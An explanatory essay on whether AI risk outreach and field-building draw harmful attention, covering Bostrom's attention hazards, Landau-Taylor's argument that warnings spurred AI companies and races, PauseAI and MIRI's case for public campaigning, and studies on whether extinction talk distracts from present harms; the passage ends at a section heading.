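# Should AI governance and field-building efforts worry about attracting the wrong kind of attention?

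## What counts as the wrong kind of attention

AI risk outreach is the deliberate effort to tell the public, experts, investors or officials that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause great harm. The people who do it hope their listeners will respond with caution, by supporting rules for AI companies, money for safety research, or perhaps a slower pace. But people rarely worry about a weak technology, so a speaker has to persuade the audience that AI could become extremely powerful before warning that building it in a hurry could end badly for everyone. An investor who hears both claims correctly may accept the first, lose interest in the second, and decide to fund the company that will get there first, because the claim about power is easier to act on.

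People who work on AI governance and field-building have the most reason to care about this. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) uses the term for the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, and also for the policy and research work that tries to make the result a good one. This includes statutes and companies' own rules about when to release a model. Field-building means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people so that a research or policy field grows. Examples in 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* include fellowships with mentors, career advice, workshops and university groups. The team that funds such projects at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by a grantmaker there. All of this work needs some publicity, because it depends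 on applicants, donors and legislators who have heard of the problem.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the vocabulary for this worry. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause it. He explicitly excluded harm from falsehoods, which matters here because people dispute the facts about AI. If a speaker exaggerates what AI will soon be able to do and investors invest heavily as a result, any resulting harm falls outside Bostrom's definition.

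He then divided information hazards by what passes from one person to another. A data hazard involves specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, and is what most people picture when they hear of dangerous information. An idea hazard involves a general idea that can be dangerous without specifics. The idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and demonstrating that such a bomb works shows rivals that the effort can succeed. In an attention hazard, the ideas or data are already "known", and the risk rises only because someone draws attention to them, which can shorten an adversary's search through the many possible ways of doing harm.

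AI risk outreach seldom contains anything like leaked instructions. A speech about AI-designed pathogens includes no genetic sequence, and a newspaper essay about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task) includes no training code. The usual defence, that everything in the speech was already public, therefore answers a charge of leaking but not a charge of attention hazard. But any mention of a subject makes it a little more salient, so calling something an attention hazard proves very little by itself. Bostrom catalogued ways information can do harm, but declined to estimate how common or serious the harms are or how they compare with the benefits.

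### Five unwanted audiences

"The wrong kind of attention" covers at least five sorts of listener, and they would do damage in quite different ways.

Some people would misuse AI, that is, use it to hurt others on purpose. Examples include a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen and a state weapons programme. Such people can learn from a warning what AI might be good for.

Others, usually meaning no harm, would build AI recklessly or sooner than anyone otherwise would have. A founder who becomes convinced that AI will decide the future may also conclude that he is the safest person to build it. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) blames people who warned about AI for persuading software entrepreneurs in this way, and counts OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, among the results.

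Governments might race each other. Landau-Taylor expects that once US officials believe AI is the key to the future, the United States will drive research for military purposes, as he says it has done with every powerful new technology in the past hundred years. He sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, but plenty of people who do expect it share his fear.

Another group is opportunists, who want the cause's money or good reputation. Landau-Taylor says that AI companies drew away researchers and funding that people worried about extinction had assembled. He says other campaigns also used the phrase "AI safety" so widely that those people switched to "AI alignment", and then lost that term too. His label of opportunist is too broad, since someone who worries about biased algorithms and calls that AI safety may be sincere. Still, a field can lose standing because of the people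 associated with it. Bostrom noted that some topics attract crackpots and that able researchers may then avoid those topics to protect their reputations, which he called a signalling hazard.

Finally, a few people might commit violence for the cause. Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, announced charges against Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20. Prosecutors allege that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman, then attacked OpenAI's headquarters, and carried a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), reporting on the court papers for the Associated Press in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*,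 quoted him on "our impending extinction". These remain allegations. At the latest hearing that ABC7 San Francisco covered, on 8 July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the defendant's mental health (*Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The evocation hazard, another of Bostrom's categories, fits this audience better than it fits the others. It arises when a vivid account triggers mental processes that a dry one would not.

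The groups overlap. A government can both race to build AI and misuse it. If a company hires away a charity's researchers, the charity may see it as an opportunist, while everyone else may see it as a reckless builder.

A precaution that works for one audience can be useless or harmful with another. Leaving out technical detail may hinder a would-be poisoner but would barely affect a government with its own laboratories. Telling builders and officials that an uncontrolled AI would harm its own makers gives them a reason to hold back, because winning the race would not protect them. The same warning would not deter someone who wants mass death, and it would make the stakes seem higher to someone already close to violence. Vetting grant applicants carefully keeps out opportunists but does nothing about a stranger who reads a newspaper. If people warning about AI avoided newspapers and spoke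 only in private to officials and rich donors, they would reach fewer lone attackers, but they would be giving the idea to people who can start a national programme or fund a new AI company.

### Three tests

It is easy to claim that a warning backfired but hard to check, because talk about AI's dangers and investment in AI have grown over the same years. It helps to ask separately whether the actor heard the warning, whether the warning changed what the actor did, and whether the outcome was worse than it would have been without the warning.

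Evidence that someone heard a warning about AI risk is often available, such as an email, a guest list or a public statement. It proves less than people tend to assume. A founder who attended a conference on AI risk heard the warning, but he may already have been planning his company. To say that the warning changed what he did, one needs some view of what he would have done without it.

Comparing a warning with silence is harder still, because it means counting the warning's effects on everyone it reached. The talk that led an investor to build AI may also have led a student into safety research or a legislator to draft a bill. If the people giving warnings stayed silent, others would keep talking about AI, and trying to suppress a topic can draw attention to it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret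 Thatcher tried to ban it.

The Altman case shows how much the answers can differ. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from spring 2026, says that Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public Discord server of PauseAI. The group campaigns for a halt to AI development and condemned the attack. If he did post there, he had certainly heard the warning. It also seems to have shaped what he did, judging by the document that prosecutors describe, though no court has tried the case and his state of mind is at issue. It is much less clear whether silence would have been safer. Transformer argues that it would not, because political organising gives angry people something better to do, and points out that decades of dire talk about the climate have not produced the violence one might have expected against oil executives. The comparison is only suggestive,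 because climate campaigners do not generally say that a handful of companies may kill everyone within a few years.

### How outreach grew

Fiction writers had long warned of dangerous machines, but organised work on AI safety dates from about 2000, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. In April of that year *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", and in July Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the field's first organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated mission until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. It turned to reducing the risk from AI only later, and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For the next dozen years the discussion stayed mostly on blogs such as *Overcoming Bias* and *LessWrong* and in a few academic centres, including the Future of Humanity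 Institute in Oxford. As late as April 2013, MIRI announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics.

The audience grew much larger the following year. Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. In January 2015 the new Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that Nate Soares of MIRI later described as the turning point for senior academics. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he helped launch OpenAI that December. In July 2017 Musk warned American state governors about AI, and about a week later Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible".

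Transformer says that in its earlier years the field deliberately kept the public out and worked through researchers, executives and policymakers, partly for fear of setting off a race. This fairly describes how the organisations preferred to operate, but it fits the celebrities less well, since a bestselling book and a BBC interview are addressed to the public.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, letting anyone with a web browser form a view of what AI could do. If the people warning about AI had stayed silent after that, they would have concealed far less than in 2005, although the point about attention hazards still applies to particular uses of AI that most people have never thought about. Mass publicity followed in 2023, with open letters, a magazine article in which Yudkowsky predicted the death of everyone on Earth, and an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England.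 In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and in March Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco that Transformer estimated drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

Street protest remained small, but by September 2026 a few posts could draw heavy news coverage. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, describes the "tsunami of media attention" after several employees of the AI company Anthropic wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligence. If he is right, much of what this publicity spreads is false, and its harms are the kind that Bostrom left out.

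Observers disagree about what people warning about AI should have done and what they should do now. Landau-Taylor argues that publicity is dangerous by default, because powerful people who come to believe in AI will build it. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book, argues for speaking openly and widely, because society will not stop a race it does not know about. Others would choose the message and audience carefully. The commentator Anton Leicht, for example, told Transformer that the field should rely on its credibility with experts, and he worries that a badly run popular movement would waste it.

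## The case for worrying

### The search argument

Someone who wants to cause mass harm has many possible methods, most of which would fail, and limited time and money to find one that might work. Bostrom called this a "vast search task" and pointed out that defenders may do part of it for the attacker. If security experts hold many conferences about viruses and rarely mention chemical weapons or conventional explosives, an attacker can guess that viruses deserve a closer look. Good analysis makes the problem worse, because an accurate ranking of a country's weak points is more useful to an enemy than a vague one.

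An attacker can gain from experts' public warnings even when every fact in them is already public, because he learns what the experts think of those facts. Falling silent does not reliably help, because an adversary may take secrecy as a sign that an idea is valuable, as Bostrom observed. People who had warned publicly about a danger for ten years would presumably attract notice if they stopped.

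Bostrom was writing here about enemies, but his reasoning also applies to people who mean no harm. Investors have to search among start-ups too, and ministries among technologies. When prominent scientists say that AI could end the human race, they tell these people which technology may matter most. A warning may persuade them more than a sales pitch, because the speaker seems to have nothing to sell.

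How useful a hint is depends on who receives it. Experts may fear something that only a large state laboratory could do, and a lone attacker who copied their priorities might waste years on it. Public alarm can also lead to vaccines, guards and tighter controls on materials, which make the feared method less attractive. Bostrom was expressing only a hope when he wrote that one "likes to believe" that studying such risks reduces them on balance.

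### Landau-Taylor's argument

Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, made the case about AI in *Palladium* magazine in January 2025. He starts from the basic argument for alarm, which is that more intelligent beings outcompete less intelligent ones, as humans outcompeted mastodons and Neanderthals, so machines much cleverer than people could do the same to us. Accepting this argument means believing that such machines are achievable and would be supremely powerful. Landau-Taylor argues that software entrepreneurs who believed both responded by building AI companies, and he cites the histories of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence.

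The same movement now lobbies governments, and to win regulation it has to persuade officials of the same two things it persuaded entrepreneurs of. Landau-Taylor expects officials to respond with a military research drive, and he thinks safety researchers would then follow the money into military laboratories, as they earlier followed it into companies. The campaign would then have sped up what it fears for a second time. He compares its record to that of environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to more coal plants being built.

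A government programme might also speed up research in other countries. Bostrom, writing about military research in general, noted that discoveries leak through spies and imitation, possibly faster as the leader's advantage grows. A country already far ahead may then gain no lasting lead by hurrying, and may only give itself and its rivals more destructive weapons sooner.

All this requires listeners to act on the claim about power despite the claim about danger, and Landau-Taylor says little about why they would. The danger itself may give them a motive. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by internetofbugs, sets out the reasoning in order to attack it: if nobody can stop all research on superintelligence, the only hope is for our side to build it first, and every other consideration must wait. A listener who thinks this way still accepts the warning, but he has moved from what the philanthropist Holden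 Karnofsky calls the caution frame, in which a hurried race endangers everyone, to the competition frame, in which what matters most is who builds it first. Telling him that superintelligence might kill its makers will restrain him only if he also believes that his rivals will hold back.

### Earlier and later versions

Landau-Taylor says he was one of many people who predicted this outcome. In 2013, he recalls, he asked a couple of leaders of the Rationalist movement, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, why they thought an awareness campaign would help, given that it could inspire people to speed up the research. One of them was the head of MIRI at the time. He says both already knew the "arms race" argument and agreed it was entirely plausible that a campaign would make things worse. By his account, neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risks or seemed especially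 interested in the question.

This is one man's memory of private conversations, published more than a decade later without naming the other people. Writing from around that time supports part of it. Shulman (2011), then at MIRI, considered whether humanity might choose to restrict and slow advanced AI, but noted that a lead in AI could bring overwhelming military advantage, so an arms race might give states reasons not to. In *AI risk & opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) asked *LessWrong* readers to help answer a list of strategic questions. These included how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race and, with a reference to Bostrom's paper, which open problems were dangerous to discuss. He also asked whether people working on AI could learn from Eric Drexler's dealings with the US government over molecular nanotechnology.

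Another early *LessWrong* post, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, discusses whether to publicise the subject at all. It reports a friend's worry that governments might take the idea more seriously, start the race earlier and leave less time for work on making AI friendly. The post also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the issues with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, so some future American officers had already heard about them.

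The leaders whom Landau-Taylor spoke to very probably knew the argument. It is harder to say whether they were indifferent to it. Muehlhauser listed it as a question that still needed an answer, and MIRI did cut back on outreach in 2013, though not necessarily for fear of a race. Landau-Taylor also concedes that the prediction was wrong in one respect. He and others had imagined a deliberate sprint against credible foreign projects, as in the Space Race, but instead American companies competed for profit. He treats this as a small correction, but it seems larger, since a company that wants profit has a reason to build AI whether or not anyone has warned it about extinction.

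Later critics changed the argument, suggesting that safety advocacy had sped up AI. Issawiki's *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety* quotes tweets by the physicist Michael Nielsen about people he knew who were building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many of the most talented, he said, seemed to have become interested partly because of safety arguments. He thought that this had probably sped up AGI and done little to make it safer. Both effects matter, because a campaign that advanced safety more than it advanced AI might still be worth running. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving repeated Nielsen's view on the 80,000 Hours podcast without endorsing it, and said he had not seen effective altruists, whose movement funds much of this work, grapple with it very much. Salon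 (2024) was blunter and claimed that "doomers" had in practice done more to accelerate AGI than the accelerationists, who want it built as fast as possible.

Two versions of this argument from 2026 come from writers who think the warnings about AI were mostly wrong. *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (BB, 2026) quotes at length an essay that Casey Mock wrote in March, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Mock compares years of talk about the most consequential technology in history to a stream of McDonald's commercials, and compares Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, to a six-year-old who has watched them all and now wants a Happy Meal. In Mock's view, people warning about AI assumed that officials would weigh their interests sensibly, and didn't allow for impulsiveness, bad faith and petty rivalry. Mock describes the risk well but assumes that Hegseth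 had heard this talk, when he could have wanted a useful tool without ever having thought about superintelligence.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that AGI is close, agreed with Mock in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that the warnings gave AI companies free publicity from nominally independent people and helped persuade the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. He had made a similar complaint about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* repeats his earlier judgement that such writing is practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic.

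Marcus also worries that melodrama about the future draws limited attention away from present harms such as cybercrime and deepfake pornography, and that people who have heard too many false alarms may ignore a real one. If exaggeration did the damage, though, the remedy is to make more accurate claims, not fewer. Marcus wants society to work much harder on AI safety and does not ask anyone to keep quiet about it.

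### How much attention a campaign adds

A little arithmetic helps to show when the worry is serious. Take an actor who might do damage if he realised what AI could do, such as a founder, a ministry or a terrorist. Let *p* be the probability that he would notice AI's potential within some period without any campaign. If he would not have noticed, let *q* be the probability that the campaign alerts him. The campaign then raises his chance of noticing by

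(1 − *p*) × *q*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.2. The campaign raises his chance of noticing by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, from 10% to 28%. If *p* were 0.9, the same campaign would add only two percentage points. So publicity raises the chance of noticing most when few people have noticed the subject, or when it concerns a use of AI that is still obscure.

People who notice may have neither the intent nor the ability to do harm. If one in ten of them wants to build AI recklessly, and one in ten of those has the money and skill, then the eighteen extra people who notice out of every hundred include 0.18 extra reckless builders, or about one for every 550 actors the campaign might reach. The fractions would surely be far smaller for mass murder, but a single success could be terrible, so a small number is not enough to dismiss the worry.

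The formula also ignores people who had already noticed, and a campaign can change what they intend. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) argues that if AI research were as stigmatized as white nationalism, researchers who are sensitive to social pressure would largely abandon it. A campaign to create that stigma might lead more people to notice but a smaller share to go ahead.

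In the first example, the campaign raises the number of actors who notice from 10 in a hundred to 28. To leave no more reckless builders than silence would have, it must dissuade about 64% of those who would otherwise have gone ahead, which would be difficult. In the second example, the number who notice rises only from 90 to 92, so dissuading a little over 2% is enough. Both calculations assume that the newly alerted actors are as reckless and as capable as the others, and that the campaign discourages people. If it instead convinces them that they must beat a rival, the share who go ahead will rise.

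### Which steps the argument needs

Landau-Taylor doubts that superintelligence is near and thinks some of the premises behind the alarm are very unlikely, but his argument does not depend on these doubts. An official who believes in superintelligence may start a crash programme whether or not the belief is true. The argument should trouble believers most, because if superintelligence is close and as dangerous as they think, a hurried programme could kill everyone. If it is a century away, the programme might waste a great deal of money and produce some nasty weapons.

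He argues separately against delay, and this argument fits badly with the rest. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so delay may only hand AGI to a less competent government. He adds that nobody can tell whether an arbitrary delay would help, because nobody knows when AGI will come. By the same reasoning, nobody can tell whether an arbitrary speeding-up would hurt, and the "own goals" he describes may have done no harm. His accusation holds only if extra years are valuable because safety research is behind, as most people warning about AI believe. It then means that they failed by their own standards, and they can't dismiss it by disagreeing with him about institutions.

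The argument's claims about what people did or will do need evidence. The claim about entrepreneurs requires that some founders would have built nothing, or built later, if nobody had warned them. For governments, Landau-Taylor relies on his generalisation about a century of American technology policy. Even if it holds, a state can both pay for a technology and restrain it, and he mentions the existing restrictions on nuclear weapons.

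Public funding doesn't always speed up research either. Near the end of the essay, he predicts that the usual plan for regulation would merely move the same research from private companies to the government, most likely with the same researchers. This would speed up the research only if the government brought money, equipment or urgency that the companies lacked.

Landau-Taylor also asks whether raising awareness will work differently on legislators than it did on technology magnates, and replies "Of course not." But what the magnates did is weak evidence about how legislators will vote, because the two groups have different powers and different things to gain. A founder who decides that AI is the key to the future can start a company and grow rich from it, while a legislator who decides the same thing can vote for a research budget, a licensing law, or both.

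## The case for speaking publicly

People who campaign publicly think voters can persuade legislators to restrain AI development. MIRI (2024) set out this view after it moved its main effort from technical research to policy and communications. It wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most capable AI systems worldwide, and it expects ordinary bargaining to reduce most legislation to "ineffective compromises". It argues that officials will pass strong enough laws only once they understand that smarter-than-human systems with the wrong goals "will kill everyone, including their children". MIRI mainly addresses officials and their staff, but it also addresses the public because elected politicians want to please their constituents.

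PauseAI makes the same argument from its experience of lobbying. Da Rui and Fournes (2026) recall in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. Fournes, who runs PauseAI and used to work in finance, compares such a politician to a fund manager, who keeps his clients if he loses money in the same year as everyone else but goes broke if he loses it alone. By this reasoning, organised voters make it less risky for a politician to act on concern about AI, because the politician is no longer acting alone. A volunteer in Australia adds that a politician's aide claimed no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although polls showed that most people were worried about it.

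Governments sometimes act without this pressure. Da Rui and Fournes note that countries reached a moratorium on human cloning with no strong constituency behind it, and a reply on PauseAI's behalf in the comments on their post concedes that it would be too strong to say politicians never move without one. They answer that companies and states have far stronger reasons to press on with AI, and that if one leader can impose a ban overnight, another can lift it just as quickly. This is a better argument for a lasting treaty than for a modest rule that costs the industry little.

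Part of the case for speaking publicly is that people who bear a risk, even a small one, have some claim to hear about it, whatever the results of telling them. Da Rui and Fournes object that companies are racing towards superintelligence "without democratic buy-in". In its *FAQ*, PauseAI asks readers whether they would join a test flight if the plane's engineers put the chance of a crash at 14%, the figure it gives for AI researchers' average estimate of the chance of disaster (the median is 5%). MIRI also objects to a lack of candour, saying that many people in more diplomatic organisations agree with it privately but give the public "the watered-down version".

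This claim covers whether a danger exists and how large it is, but hardly extends to how to cause it. It also isn't absolute, since some of the people a warning is meant to inform might prefer not to get it if it made the catastrophe more likely.

If campaigners stopped speaking publicly, companies with products to sell would have more influence over the discussion. PauseAI says that businesses generally play down risks to attract customers and investors. It cites Altman's appearance before the US Senate in May 2023, when he answered a question about his old post on extinction by talking about jobs. PauseAI also disputes the suspicion that companies invented the extinction story. By its account, OpenAI first mentioned the risk on 22 May 2023, three weeks after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about it and many years after Bostrom and Yudkowsky had done so. This chronology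 doesn't address Marcus's complaint that the companies profit from a story other people started.

Companies have since become more open. Da Rui and Fournes quote Anthropic as saying that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. If the subject is left to companies, the greater danger may now be that they would choose the remedy, rather than that nobody would mention the problem.

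Secrecy also keeps defenders ignorant, a problem biologists know well. A ministry cannot prepare for a danger it has never been told about, and a young researcher cannot decide to work on one. In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI says the core problem in politics is a lack of information and of any emotional grasp of the risk. Private briefings could supply some of this, but they reach only the people the briefer thought to invite.

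### The saturation argument

Publicity could still do more harm than good if it mostly alerted people who would do damage. Many campaigners reply that those people already know about AI, because products, investment and company announcements now draw so much attention to it that a campaign adds little.

Officials did not need protests to learn that AI mattered. When Da Rui and Fournes wrote in mid-2026, PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in about three years, across more than 15 countries. Its London march that February, which they call the largest AI safety protest to date, drew about 300 people. They also cite reports that Beijing was preparing a $295 billion plan for a network of data centres, roughly half a million times what PauseAI had spent. In the six months before they wrote, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had reached the front pages and Pope Leo XIV had devoted his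 first encyclical to AI.

Most founders, investors and ministries are therefore now close to the second case worked out earlier, where *p* is 0.9, *q* is 0.2 and a campaign adds only two percentage points.

The argument does not justify publicity before 2022, when fewer founders and officials took powerful AI seriously, or publicity about little-known ways of using AI to hurt people. If only one attacker in twenty would have thought of a method, the same campaign adds 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 percentage points, no matter how famous chatbots have become.

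It also treats noticing as something that happens once. In the discussion of *How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful*, one participant objects that attention isn't binary. Governments "could still pay less attention", because countless other subjects compete for it and they may never focus on AI if nobody keeps bringing it up. The formula can account for this if *p* is the chance that a government makes AI one of its few top priorities. If that chance is 0.3 without a campaign, a campaign with the same *q* adds 14 percentage points. A government that only knows about AI may fund some research, while one that makes it a top priority is in a position to race. Saturation is therefore a better answer to the worry that campaigns tip off investors than to the worry that they excite ministers about AI.

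Speaking publicly also does less good once people know about AI, so campaigners must tell them something more than that it exists. Some evidence suggests that people have been slower to recognize AI's danger than its power. Noah Wilson, who argues for a mass movement, cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 67% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, yet 72% worried about it little or not at all.

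Brief exposure to the argument seems to shift newcomers' views. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience of a talk at Harvard on the probability that AI companies, largely unimpeded, would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Among the 89 people who answered before and after, the median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was the speaker.

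Wilson's own pilot study is weaker. He gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, one of four short texts and asked how it had affected them. Of these, 79% reported more concern, but a question like that encourages people to report an effect.

People who feel more worried don't necessarily write to a legislator. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while threats to jobs and children had the most. This is a problem for anyone who wants a mass movement about extinction. MIRI would presumably reply, as it does to advisers who urge tact, that only "the full unvarnished message" will motivate measures as drastic as the ones it wants.

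### The dispute over press coverage

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and a Fox News reporter soon asked about the subject at a White House briefing. A forum post from that time, *Keep Making AI Safety News*, called this the field's biggest success so far and urged people in the field to accept any interview they were offered. It predicted that coverage would bring money and researchers into safety work, make companies more careful and help politicians to regulate. Because news cycles end quickly, the post argued, keeping up the volume of coverage mattered much more than choosing words carefully or avoiding hostile reporters. It offered as a model Pete Buttigieg, a small-town mayor who appeared on every programme that would have him and ended up in the US cabinet.

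A commenter objected that attention had generally not been good for causes, since public figures get "cancelled" and global warming became a partisan issue. The post did not discuss how extinction risk might become politicised in the same way, or who might try to co-opt it. The commenter also thought that reporters press their guests into roles, such as the radical or the enemy of the AI companies, and that people who stop choosing their words will say things they don't believe. The author replied that being imprecise is very different from being dishonest. According to a longer version of the argument, there is some trade-off between clarity and coverage, but probably fewer than a quarter of news items would be hostile, and one bad interview would probably do little harm.

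The author was right that attention would not last by itself. About two years later, Wilson complained that the major media had mostly stopped covering extinction, and that journalists had treated the fight over OpenAI's leadership as a corporate drama. But this does not answer the commenter, who worried about what happens when a cause gets attention.

The worry about co-option came up again in 2026, in the discussion under Da Rui and Fournes's post. One participant relayed an argument from a group chat that if amateurs build widespread public opposition to AI, skilled political operators will take it over. The US government created the Interstate Commerce Commission to protect the public from the railroads, but the commission may have ended up helping the railroads suppress competition. AI companies might likewise set up a sham self-regulatory body, use it to forbid everyone else's research,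 and continue their own in the name of safety. The participant did not think this risk outweighed the benefits of campaigning for a halt.

PauseAI's representatives accept that the threat is real and say they have organised against it. They make one specific demand, an international treaty, which outsiders would find hard to distort without being noticed. They avoid party politics, and the central organisation can withdraw a national chapter's right to use the name. These precautions are sensible, but no determined attempt at capture has tested them yet.

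Drift away from extinction risk may be the more immediate problem. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances, though he says the group keeps its message to politicians on extinction. Someone who attended the London march reports that PauseAI's speaker did not mention extinction. The same person disputes Da Rui and Fournes's claim that people who came because of present harms converged on the demand for a pause, and remembers only tables of people listing their different concerns.

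*Explaining the Joke*, by a PauseAI supporter, collects several other arguments from critics that campaigning defeats itself. Campaigning now may use up political capital that the cause will need later, make its supporters look like alarmists, or let non-experts blur the message. On protests, PauseAI replies that there is "no evidence for a 'backfire' effect" unless they turn violent. That is a sweeping claim, and it concerns whether protests put people off a cause, whereas Landau-Taylor's charge is about listeners who find the warning persuasive and then start a company or a weapons programme.

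Da Rui and Fournes come closer to answering him. They write that one way their movement could fail is that people might hear it as a call for the West alone to stop, which would feed the fear that China will win. To prevent this, they propose asking only for a binding international treaty and building support in Asia, where they had contacts but no organised presence. Asking for a treaty gives an anxious official an alternative to racing, though he still has to believe that the other side would sign.

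### Whether talk of extinction displaces present harms

Some critics, including Marcus, fear that publicity about extinction takes attention from the harms AI already does. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Few people who made or denied the claim of distraction that year offered any evidence.

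Grunewald (2023) looked for evidence that publicity about extinction crowds out attention to AI's other harms, examining new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of people who work on AI ethics, grants to their organisations, and the parallel with environmentalism. President Biden's executive order on AI, which followed months of publicity about extinction, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after giving it $570,000 over five years in 2021. Prominent critics of AI gained followers faster during the publicity than before it. However, three of the four discussions of risk at the Bletchley Park summit dealt with subjects related to extinction, which Grunewald took as some evidence of crowding out.

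Grunewald used the search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics and names, controlling for interest in AI generally. Ten of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 for copyright, a rise of 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, and a slight fall for "AI ethics".

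Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, called each strand weak and admitted that the model probably left out other causes. ChatGPT had raised interest in everything about AI, so work on present harms could have grown quickly in 2023 and still have grown less than it would have without the talk of extinction. The analysis also covered barely half a year, and foundations take many months to change course. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) judged the claim of distraction "largely unsupported", but it drew partly on Grunewald, so the two are not independent.

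Experiments avoid the problem of timing, because the researchers decide who sees what. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third studies. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe.

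One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (*P* = 0.051). The third study was larger and found no such drop, which is fairly good evidence that people can read a frightening headline about extinction and still worry about deepfakes.

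Editors and legislators face a tighter constraint than readers do, because a front page has limited space and a parliament has limited time. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple story about distracted individuals, but treats the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms harder to see. Settling the question would require comparing similar newspapers, funders or legislatures with and without a surge of talk about extinction, which is difficult because the 2023 surge reached nearly all of them at once.

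## The case for choosing the message and the audience

Some people who want the public to hear about AI risk think much of the talk about it is careless. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued in January 2023 for spreading certain ideas widely and being wary of others. He began with a simplified story in which someone who wants a friend to worry about AI must first explain how powerful it could become. The friend understands that before he understands why haste is dangerous, says that people or countries he likes must build powerful AI before anyone else, and goes to help them.

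Karnofsky's explanation was that the point about power is easier to understand. Most people already know what it means for a company or an army to get a powerful technology before its rivals. To see why haste is dangerous, the friend would have to follow a longer argument about how an AI could end up with goals its makers never intended, why testing might miss this, and why the winner of a race would suffer along with everyone else. If he stops halfway through that argument, he has only a reason to race.

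### Caution and competition

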